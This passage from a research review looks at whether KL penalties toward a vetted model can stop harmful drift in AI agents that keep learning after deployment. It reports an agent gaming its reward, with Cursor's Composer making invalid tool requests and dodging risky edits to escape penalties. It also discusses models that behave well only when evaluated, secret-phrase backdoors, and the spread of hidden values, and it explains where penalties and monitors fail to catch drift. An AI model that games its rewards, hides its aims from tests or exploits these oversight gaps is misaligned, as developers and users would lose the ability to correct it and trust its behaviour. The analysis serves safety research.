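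| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random helpful examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected helpful examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty prevented more than 90% of the emergent misalignment. It did about as well on the larger model, where it cut the misalignment rate from 30.3% to 2.8%. With LoRA, the penalty added little training overhead, because switching off the trained adapter recovers the original model.

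This success is surprising given the earlier failures of penalties computed on new inputs, as in the photograph classifier that learned digits. One possible reason is that the harmful training examples and the general questions change the model in similar ways. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared a model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on training prompts overlapped moderately or strongly with those on evaluation prompts. If a single change produces both the bad medical advice and the bad general answers, a penalty that opposes that change on medical questions will also protect the model's answers to general questions.

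The feature penalty had almost no effect at any strength over a hundredfold range. It didn't reduce learning of the harmful task either, so it may have been too weak.

Kaczér and colleagues rate the selected examples as the best defence overall, partly because the model could still learn the narrow harmful task. They wanted a defence that a company could build into a fine-tuning service without frustrating customers who want unusual behaviour. For an agent anchored to a vetted model, still being able to learn the harmful task is a disadvantage. After medical training with selected examples, the smaller model gave misaligned answers to only 1.5% of general questions but to 52% of medical ones. With the KL penalty, it gave misaligned answers to 36% of medical questions. On the larger model, the KL penalty also did better on general questions, with 2.8% misaligned answers compared with 4.5%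 for the selected examples. Raising the share of selected examples from 5% to 50% reduced the 4.5% to 0.3%.

### What the penalty keeps a model from learning

All of those results come from runs with a penalty strength of λ = 0.1. At 0.03, the smaller model learned the harmful tasks almost as well as with no penalty, and the rate of misaligned general answers fell from 18.8% to 10.7%. At 0.3, emergent misalignment practically disappeared, but the model also gave misaligned answers to fewer than 5% of questions on the training subject. A moderate penalty can therefore reduce the spread of a behaviour without preventing the behaviour itself, while a strong one mostly stops the model from learning the behaviour.

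The KL penalty restricts useful changes to the model as well as harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning solved 30% to 38% of these problems, depending on which symbols had changed. With the KL penalty, the model solved 1% or fewer, no better than before training. None of the other defences prevented it from learning the task. When the symbols kept their normal meanings, the penalty did not hurt performance.

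The strength of the penalty doesn't fully explain such a complete failure. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of one in a million. If training minimizes the usual loss on that token plus 0.1 times the KL divergence, the optimal probability for the correct token is about 91% with forward KL and 69% with reverse KL. A fully trained model should therefore have chosen it most of the time. One pass over the data may not have been enough training, or the two losses may have been on different scales.

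On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the penalty didn't hinder learning. The model's score rose from 0% to 44.6% with the penalty and to 41.6% without it. Faroese has about 70,000 speakers and rarely appears in the data used to train chat models, so the model had a lot to learn. However, the answers were extracts from a passage supplied with the question, and the original model probably assigned them a far higher probability than it did the answers to sums with redefined symbols.

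Kaczér and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% with a KL coefficient of 0.1, and to 78% with a coefficient of 0.3. With a coefficient of 1.0, accuracy fell from 66% to 61%.

### How lasting the protection is

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues also suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty. But according to Kaczér and colleagues, minimal training without the penalty was enough to make the misalignment general.

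Soligo and colleagues argue that this happens because general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than misalignment confined to one subject. It requires smaller weight changes and is a more stable solution. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset, and none produced a well-trained model that fitted the data equally well and was clearly better aligned on other questions.

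If this explanation is right, the KL penalty discourages the general solution only while it is part of the training objective. A developer would have to include the penalty in every later update. Anyone who could fine-tune the agent without the penalty, such as a customer with access to the weights, could quickly undo its effect.

Evidence about how easily models recover is less reliable. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to return to normal after training on just a few good examples, but this depended largely on differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

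*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that misalignment rates shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the rates don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Some of Kaczér and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After fine-tuning on code without security flaws, their smaller model still gave misaligned answers to 1.3% of general questions and incoherent answers to 10.7%. When they rescored some of the answers with a stronger judge, the ranking of the defences stayed the same, although the absolute scores could change. Most of their figures come from single runs, so small differences between defences mean little.

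Their test also covers a narrow range of behaviour. The model answered two dozen set questions after one short training run. It didn't have to carry out a long task, use tools or respond to a user who kept pressing it, and the experiment didn't follow it through the hundreds of updates a deployed agent might receive. Even consistently good answers would be only indirect evidence about the model's values.

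### Penalties on safety prompts

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to choose the anchor inputs more deliberately. If the original model meets its developer's aims exactly, the loss of any safety skill equals the average KL divergence from that model on the inputs relevant to that skill. Those inputs may be very different from the fine-tuning data.

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a forward KL penalty on 100 safety examples, mostly harmful requests that a model should refuse. They found that simply adding such a penalty to the user's training loss is unreliable, because the two can push the weights in opposite directions. The gradients of the two losses were almost unrelated when the user's data was harmless, but they increasingly opposed each other as the share of harmful examples in that data rose.

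Their remedy is to edit the user's gradient before each update. If g is the gradient of the user's loss and s is the gradient of the safety penalty, training checks whether g·s is negative. If it is, training replaces g with

g − (g·s / ‖s‖²) s

which removes the part of g that would increase the safety penalty. For example, if s = (1, 0) and g = (−3, 2), the edited gradient is (0, 2). The update can still follow the second direction, where the two losses don't conflict. Training then adds the safety gradient itself, so the model also moves back toward the reference.

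A strong enough reward for harmful behaviour will always overcome an ordinary penalty. This method instead removes the part of the user's gradient that opposes the penalty, however large that part is. The protection is guaranteed only for small steps and only for the safety examples in the current batch. Like other output penalties, it also can't take effect until the model has begun to drift.

Yi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 1,000 examples of which 5% to 25% were harmful. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe response and the model's accuracy on reviews.

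| Method | Unsafe responses, 5% harmful data | Unsafe responses, 25% harmful data | Average accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

Mixing in safety examples worked as well as SafeGrad when few of the user's examples were harmful, and failed when many were. SafeGrad lowered accuracy on the reviews by about half a point. But judging reviews is an easy task that requires little change in the model, so accuracy might drop more on a harder one.

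Researchers have tried to protect safety behaviour with weight penalties too. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) applies EWC with safety training as the old task and the user's data as the new one. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) uses approximate Fisher values to penalize movement in the weight directions that matter most to alignment. It estimates these values from gradients that training already computes, so the estimates add little computation. If those gradients come only from the user's examples, they may be a poor guide to which weights the model needs for refusing. Confident refusals also have low Fisher values, which is a problem for both methods.

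### Stronger penalties for riskier examples

Another way to aim a penalty is to vary its strength. Goel and colleagues estimate the risk of each batch of training data as a number s between 0 and 1, and set the weight of the KL penalty to

β = βmin + (βmax − βmin) × s

The loss on the user's task has weight 1 − β, where β is higher for riskier examples, so the model learns mainly from harmless examples and changes little on dangerous ones. The risk estimate comes either from another language model that rates the answers or from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity before it starts to answer.

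The tests used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the first test, every training example was harmful. In the second, 100 examples taught the model to think of itself as completely obedient. In the third, half the examples showed proper refusals and the other half taught the model to comply when a request contained a secret phrase. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the five models. In the third test, these harmful requests contained the secret phrase.

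| Training data | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed constraint | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 3.9% | 96.9% | 8.8% | 5.4% |
| Obedient identity | 2.0% | 17.1% | 10.5% | 8.8% |
| Secret phrase | n/a | 76.0% | 32.6% | 9.9% |

Goel and colleagues argue that fixed-strength constraints force a choice between safety and useful learning. In the first test, though, the fixed constraint provided most of the protection. Every example in that test was dangerous, so an adaptive penalty had no differences in risk to respond to. The adaptive penalty did much better in the secret-phrase test, which is more informative because it mixes safe and harmful examples. Goel and colleagues also report that their models remained competitive at mathematics and following ordinary instructions.

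Relative to the damage, protection was weakest in the obedience test, where the adaptive penalty prevented only a little over half of the increase in harmful compliance. This may be because the examples don't look dangerous one at a time. CodeBot's conversations wouldn't either, so a risk estimate for single examples could miss what the model learns from thousands of them together.

The secret-phrase test also shows that anchoring to an imperfect model can limit safety improvements, because the penalty keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Before training, the two Qwen models complied with 17% and 19% of harmful requests that lacked the phrase. Ordinary fine-tuning on the refusals in the data reduced this to about 3% for each, but fine-tuning with the adaptive penalty reduced it only to 12% and 13%.

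### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A risk estimate helps even less when nothing in the training data reveals the problem. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait generates data that seem unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those data acquires the trait. This happens most reliably when both started from the same model. An agent that learns from text written by other copies of itself could pick up traits this way.

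Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested a KL penalty against subliminal learning in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. The penalty is forward KL toward the original model, computed on the teacher's answers. It stays at full strength for the first of three passes over the data and then fades to zero. They tried it on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, whose teachers had been told to love a particular animal.

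When students learned from worked mathematics answers, their probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points without the penalty and 0.9 with it. Their mathematics scores rose by an average of 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it. The penalty reduced the gain more for one model, Llama-3-8B, which improved by 34.8 points without it and 27.5 with it.

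In another experiment, the teacher solved mathematics problems in French, and the student then answered questions in English. The table compares different timings of the penalty. The share of French answers is averaged over all of training.

| When the penalty applied | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
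| First pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

A penalty applied early in training suppressed the French answers and still let the model learn mathematics, but a constant penalty prevented most of the learning. The averages put a late penalty at a disadvantage because they include the passes before it began, but it also produced much lower mathematics accuracy than the early penalty.

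These results seem to conflict with those of Soligo and colleagues, who found that misalignment spread soon after the penalty ended. Here the student kept answering in English through two further passes without any penalty. The difference may lie in the data. Training on harmful medical answers keeps rewarding harm, while a student can get better at mathematics without changing the language it uses with English speakers. Yanagisawa and colleagues also couldn't reliably transmit misalignment through unrelated data, so their evidence covers preferences and style rather than safety. A developer who relied on it to remove a penalty early would be taking a risk.

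### Making the reference model harder to change

All of these defences depend on whoever does the later training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the original safety training so that its effects better survive ordinary fine-tuning. The method trains the model to keep its average reward as high as possible under the worst change that later training could make within a certain KL divergence.

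The worst nearby policy reweights the model's answers in favour of those with low rewards. It multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(−r/τ), where r is the answer's reward and τ is smaller when the permitted divergence is larger. This leads to a training objective of

−τ ln(average of exp(−r/τ))

with the average taken over the model's own answers, plus the usual KL penalty toward the model before safety training.

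Suppose one policy earns a reward of 0.8 on every answer. Another earns 1 on 85% of its answers and 0 on the rest, for a higher average of 0.85. At τ = 0.2, the new objective scores the first policy at 0.8 and the second at only 0.37. The second policy gives some bad answers, and later training could make them common.

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models this way on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and compared them with models trained on the same prompts with GRPO. They then fine-tuned all the models on general instructions or school mathematics with no special protection. Afterward, the robust models still refused more of the harmful requests than the GRPO models did. This wasn't because they had learned less from fine-tuning, since the robust Mistral model scored 56.2% in mathematics afterward, compared with 55.5% for the GRPO model.

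In a separate test of abilities, the benefit was large. Two versions of a mathematics model each scored 73.0% in mathematics before they learned to write code. Afterwards, their coding scores were almost identical, but the version trained with GRPO scored 42.3% in mathematics and the robust version scored 64.5%.

Robust training slowed the loss of safety but did not stop it. In both kinds of model, the safety reward fell as the KL divergence from the starting point grew. Most of the fine-tuning runs ended at a divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, and Sabbaghi and colleagues chose τ for that range. An agent that drifts further over many updates would move outside that range. In another test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to make the safety-trained models more helpful, which can conflict with caution. The models with more robust safety training again kept more of their safety,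 but ended up slightly less helpful than the others.

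## What would a penalty toward a vetted model leave unprotected in a deployed agent?

Several systems already train agents after release. Some include a weak KL penalty, while others limit the size of each update or test a new version before it goes live. A strong penalty toward a vetted model would oppose much of the drift these systems allow, but it would leave gaps, and some would remain even if the penalty were stronger.

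### How current systems limit learning after release

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a service that trains a model on its own conversations while it is in use. In the test, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters had to follow several rules while another model tried to make it break them. The attacker had up to three attempts per scenario and adapted to the results. A program rewarded the Qwen model only when its reply followed every rule. The service updated a LoRA adapter as the Qwen model worked through five groups of 20 scenarios.

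The table gives averages over nine runs. Forgetting is how many points success on earlier groups ended below its best level.

| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.2% | n/a |
| Feedback added to the prompt, weights unchanged | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation | 75.2% | 4.2 |

PPO and REINFORCE++, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, both used a KL penalty of strength 0.01, and halving it made little difference. That is unsurprising, because at 0.01, under the earlier formula for the best policy, 1 extra point of reward multiplies an action's odds by e¹⁰⁰. Fallah and colleagues don't specify which reference model the penalty used.

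In self-distillation, a "teacher" copy of the model is given feedback on the previous attempt, and the learning model trains to match the teacher's outputs. The teacher's weights move 1% of the way toward the learning model's at each update, so the teacher is an anchor that slowly drifts. The original weights make up half of the teacher's weights after 69 updates and less than 1% after 460. The model trained with self-distillation forgot the least, but every scenario rewarded it for obeying its rules, so the experiment is weak evidence about behaviour that later rewards don't support.

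*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) checks each update after training instead of penalizing drift during it. The anchor inputs are questions about facts from earlier updates, and damage on them can be measured as lost accuracy, lost confidence or KL divergence. If the damage exceeds a set limit, a gate shrinks the update until the damage is within the limit, or rejects it if even a tenth of the update does too much.

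A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned eight items from a question-answering dataset, one after another. With a KL limit of 0.7 bits per token on each update (about 0.49 nats), the final model was 1.56 bits from the original. A limit of 0.5 bits reduced the total only to 1.46. Limiting each update therefore didn't keep the total within the same limit. A rolling anchor in reinforcement learning has the same problem.

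The stricter KL limit also left average accuracy on the eight items 2.5 points below the original model's, while the looser one raised it by 1.9 points and the accuracy gate raised it by 5.0. With 12 runs per gate, these differences may be mostly noise. Hoy and Celik report no run without a gate, so we can't tell from their results how much forgetting the gates prevented.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates a personal agent's weights after every 16 training samples from its conversations. A judge model turns the user's next message into a reward and, where possible, a hint about what the agent should have done. The loss formula for personal agents caps the effect of each update but has no term for distance from a reference model. For general agents, which learn from tasks such as operating a computer, the paper uses a KL coefficient of 0.01.

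The coding company Cursor trains its commercial model, Composer, this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after training on billions of tokens of user interactions. Cursor tests each version for regressions before release and monitors how the model behaves in use. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main training of Composer 2, which uses simulated coding sessions, includes a KL term, but Jackson and colleagues mention none for the updates based on real user interactions.

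The startup Trajectory offers clients similar retraining for openly available models. According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory's founders consider this much safer than unsupervised self-improvement because people stay in control of the training.

### Rare situations

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action 0.1% of the time in some situation, and later training raises this to 90%. With the learning model first, the KL divergence in that situation is

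0.9 ln(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.999) ≈ 5.9 nats

If the situation arises in one conversation in 10,000 and nothing else changes, the average divergence is about 0.0006 nats. If the agent instead shifts one harmless choice of wording from 50/50 to 52/48 in every conversation, the average is larger, at 0.0008 nats.

A developer could use KL divergence as a budget, starting with a policy known to be safe and letting the agent move slightly further from it at each stage of deployment. This is safer than suddenly giving an unfamiliar agent important work. But a budget limits random drift much better than it limits optimization, because training can concentrate the change where it increases reward most. An average budget of 0.01 nats would allow the harmful change above in one conversation in 590. Every safe policy may therefore have an unsafe one within any reasonable distance of it.

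A penalty can handle rare situations better than a budget can. If the trainer computes the penalty on the same conversations that supply the rewards, a situation's rarity reduces the penalty and the reward equally. By the earlier formula, the best policy then takes the harmful action 90% of the time only if that action's reward advantage is about 9.1 times β, however rare the situation is.

This reply assumes that the agent learns the harmful action in the rare situation itself. The agent could also learn the action as a side effect of training on ordinary conversations, and the penalty can't counteract this until the rare situation appears among the anchor inputs. If each update uses 16 random samples, as in Wang and colleagues' system, a situation that makes up one in 10,000 samples would appear in about one in 625 updates.

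The developer can choose anchor inputs deliberately instead of relying on ordinary traffic. If the rare situation made up a tenth of the anchor inputs, the same change would raise the average divergence by 0.59 nats, which would be easy to detect. But someone has to think of the situation first, because a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of not including it.

Researchers may also mistake a real change for noise. When Hoy and Celik averaged the drift per update, they left out values more than five standard deviations from the median. They explain that such values typically come from tokens to which the reference model gave almost no probability and the updated model gave much more. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of factual questions, but in a deployed agent, an action that the vetted model would almost never have taken may be the most important one to investigate.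 Large divergences are also hard to estimate. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* warns that a formula common in open-source training software gives extremely variable estimates when the KL divergence is large.

### Faults in the vetted model

A penalty toward the vetted model tends to preserve its faults, including any that evaluators missed. Suppose the model leaks private data 90% of the time when a request contains a certain phrase. If nobody uses the phrase, training won't directly change this behaviour. Ordinary forgetting might still weaken it, but a penalty that happened to cover the phrase would prevent that.

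Even feedback that discourages the leak has to overcome the penalty. If leaking earns a reward 1 lower than not leaking, the best policy at β = 1 still leaks 77% of the time. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, it almost never leaks. So a penalty strong enough to protect good behaviour from bad feedback also makes flaws like this leak harder to correct.

A hidden aim could be harder to find than a hidden habit, since a model that behaved well only because it expected to be evaluated might pass every test. A penalty would then keep later versions close to a model that was already waiting for a chance to act differently.

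The penalty doesn't create the fault, since an agent without one would start from the same flawed weights, and unrestricted learning could make it worse. Evaluators can also keep studying a frozen reference after release, and what they find is more likely to apply to an agent that has stayed close to it. With a new version every five hours, evaluators who took a month to study one model would finish 144 versions late.

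This is a good reason to prefer a stable model over a drifting one, provided the evaluators keep looking for faults and the developer replaces the reference model when they find one. The quality of the original evaluation matters more as the penalty gets stronger.

### Changes that bypass training

Many agents learn by writing notes that the model reads later, with no change to its weights. A penalty that applies only during weight training would not affect these agents. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes continual learning as currently "entirely explicit", with software adding passages from databases of text files to an agent's prompt, though Cursor's updates show that not all continual learning works this way.

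An agent's notes can change its behaviour about as quickly as training can. Wang and colleagues simulated a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with unstated preferences about how the agent should write. They counted the sessions needed before the agent met those preferences from its first reply. When each user had a separate agent, training the weights took 15.0 sessions on average, and two memory systems took 15.1 each. When the three users shared one model, training the weights took 10.3 sessions, while the memory systems took 14.5 and 14.9.

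These preferences concerned formatting, length and tone, which are easy to describe in a note. Notes did not help in Fallah and colleagues' experiment, where adding feedback to the prompt lowered the success rate from 27.2% to 24.1%. An instruction to be less suspicious of one user might be more like these preferences than like the feedback in that experiment.

An output penalty normally compares the two models on the same input, so if their weights are identical, the divergence is zero whatever the agent's notes contain. A developer could instead give the notes to the agent but not to the vetted model. That comparison would detect a note that made the agent refuse less often, but it would also detect every useful note, such as a reminder of which programming language a team uses. The developer could use a large divergence to decide where to look, but would still have to check whether anything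 was wrong.

People can read, edit and delete an agent's notes, but notes also make evaluation harder, as the 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains. An agent may accumulate months of memories in which one event leads to the next. Evaluators can invent a large set of memories before release, but imitating such a history is much harder. Good results from an agent with an empty memory may therefore not carry over to the same agent a year later.

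A model might change its own weights without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited some of its weights directly. Its best edit raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. A penalty in a training objective has no effect on such an edit, because no training takes place. A developer could still test the edited model before using it, and the researchers want a person to approve each edit.

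### The same answers for different reasons

Two coding agents might both report every bug they find in their own work, one because its users need to know and the other because users rate it higher for being open. Their outputs would match on ordinary tasks but might differ when an agent has made an embarrassing mistake that the user could never discover. If training turned the first agent into the second, an output penalty would detect the change only if the anchor inputs included such a case.

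One reply is that an anchored agent starts with the vetted model's weights, and so with its motives. To escape the penalty, training would have to change those motives while leaving the outputs on all anchor inputs nearly the same, which may be unlikely to happen by chance. The experiments on emergent misalignment offer some support, since a KL penalty computed only on narrow harmful examples prevented most of the bad answers to general questions.

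The reply is weaker for an agent that can tell tests from real work, as the imaginary CodeBot can, because a reward for behaving differently during real work would encourage it to do so.

An agent's motives matter here because they influence what it does on inputs outside the anchor set, and no anchor set covers every input. If two agents gave the same outputs on every input they would ever receive, a difference in their motives would have no practical effect. A penalty on outputs can narrow the range of untested behaviour, but measuring it on any set of inputs can't show why the agent behaves as it does.

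### Changes that a developer wants

A penalty toward the vetted model also resists corrections, because KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change is an improvement. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists faster correction among the possible benefits of continual learning. If an agent handles an unfamiliar situation badly, its developer could quickly train it to do better, which might work more reliably than adding another instruction to its prompt. A strong penalty would reduce that benefit.

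Moral views can improve as well. People have extended their moral concern to animals partly by reflecting on values they already held, and an agent might make similar progress. Some developers want their models to reflect in this way. The essay quotes Anthropic's document on the values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic hopes Claude will endorse those values after careful reflection, and wants to know if Claude comes to disagree. A penalty toward an earlier version would oppose a change in values that came from such reflection, even if Anthropic agreed with the change.

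The developer could get around this by training a copy on its own corrections without the penalty, evaluating the copy and then making it the new reference. The penalty would still apply to what the agent learns from user feedback.

That is a reasonable answer for known mistakes, although corrections would have to wait for the evaluation. It works less well for moral progress, because evaluators would need to recognise a better moral view that differed from the one they had vetted, and they might reject it for the same reason they would reject a harmful one. Each replacement of the reference also moves the anchor, so small misjudgements could add up.

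### Three ways an agent's goals could change

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways that learning after release could change an agent's goals, and a penalty would affect each differently.

The most direct risk is training on data that the developer did not choose. Before release, a company can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. After release, the agent learns from whatever work people give it, and becomes more like an agent that does well at that work. The essay compares this to people who learn on the job, such as salespeople who become more manipulative over time. It also cites Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which a student used the agent for homework and did not want to appear to rely on AI. The agent learned to leave out bold text, numbered lists and other formatting that suggests AI use.

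Cursor's users caused similar problems without intending to. The company at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool, so those examples earned no negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor noticed the second problem through monitoring and fixed both by changing how it calculated rewards.

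A penalty toward a vetted model would slow this kind of change, because the new behaviour appears in the same conversations that produce the reward. It would have discouraged Composer's broken requests if the vetted version rarely made them. But the reward would still have reinforced those requests until Cursor corrected it.

Second, the agent might reorganize its values by thinking about them. Richard Ngo, whom the essay quotes, calls this value systematization. The agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as a person with ordinary moral views might become a utilitarian. Conflicts between goals could prompt this, as when an agent can't be both helpful and harmless and must decide which matters more. So could a new understanding of the world. An agent that cared about conscious beings might conclude that consciousness doesn't exist in the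 way it had assumed.

Such reflection will probably matter more in agents that can save their conclusions, according to the essay, which also notes that other researchers disagree about whether it will happen. A penalty would do little against it, because a broad principle can give the same answers as the old values in almost every familiar case and differ only in unusual ones. The penalty also wouldn't apply to a conclusion the agent has saved as a note unless later training built that conclusion into the weights and changed the outputs on the anchor inputs.

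Values could also spread from one copy of an agent to another through shared memories or shared weight updates. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that values aimed at long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give a copy a reason to shape later ones. If all copies share their weight updates, a single penalty can slow the spread in all of them at once, but it can't slow spread through shared memories. The three processes could also reinforce each other. For example, one copy could pick up a bad goal from its work, turn it into a general principle and pass that on.

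The essay argues that all of these risks are worse when updates are unbounded, meaning the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. A fixed anchor pulls the agent back but doesn't strictly bound its updates, because a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. A gate that always compared the agent with the vetted model could strictly limit measured drift, but only on the inputs where the developer measured it.

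Limits may also make agents less capable, and the essay suggests that the hardest work, such as cancer research, might require unbounded changes to the weights. According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents with unbounded updates that people can't interpret, but open-source versions will probably appear once continual learning is common. If those are much more capable, companies may feel pressure to follow.

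As a further safeguard, the essay suggests regular character training, in which the developer briefly retrains the agent on its intended character before each new release, perhaps every day. This resembles replay of the original safety training. Unlike a penalty toward the vetted model, it can teach the agent to behave better than that model did.

Nightly character training could limit drift. Suppose the vetted model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, which is a log-odds of 4.6. Each day's work lowers the log-odds by 1, and each night's training reverses half of the accumulated loss. The loss eventually settles at 2 before each night's training and 1 after it, so refusals range between about 93% and 97%. Without the training, they would fall below 50% on the fifth day. If users' rewards lowered the log-odds by 2 a day instead, both losses would double, and refusals would drop to about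 65% by the end of each day.

The essay reports no experiment on regular character training, and the training's effect on an agent's motives would be as hard to verify as a penalty's. The training also changes only the weights, so notes that encourage bad behaviour could still influence the agent unless the training had taught it to disregard them.
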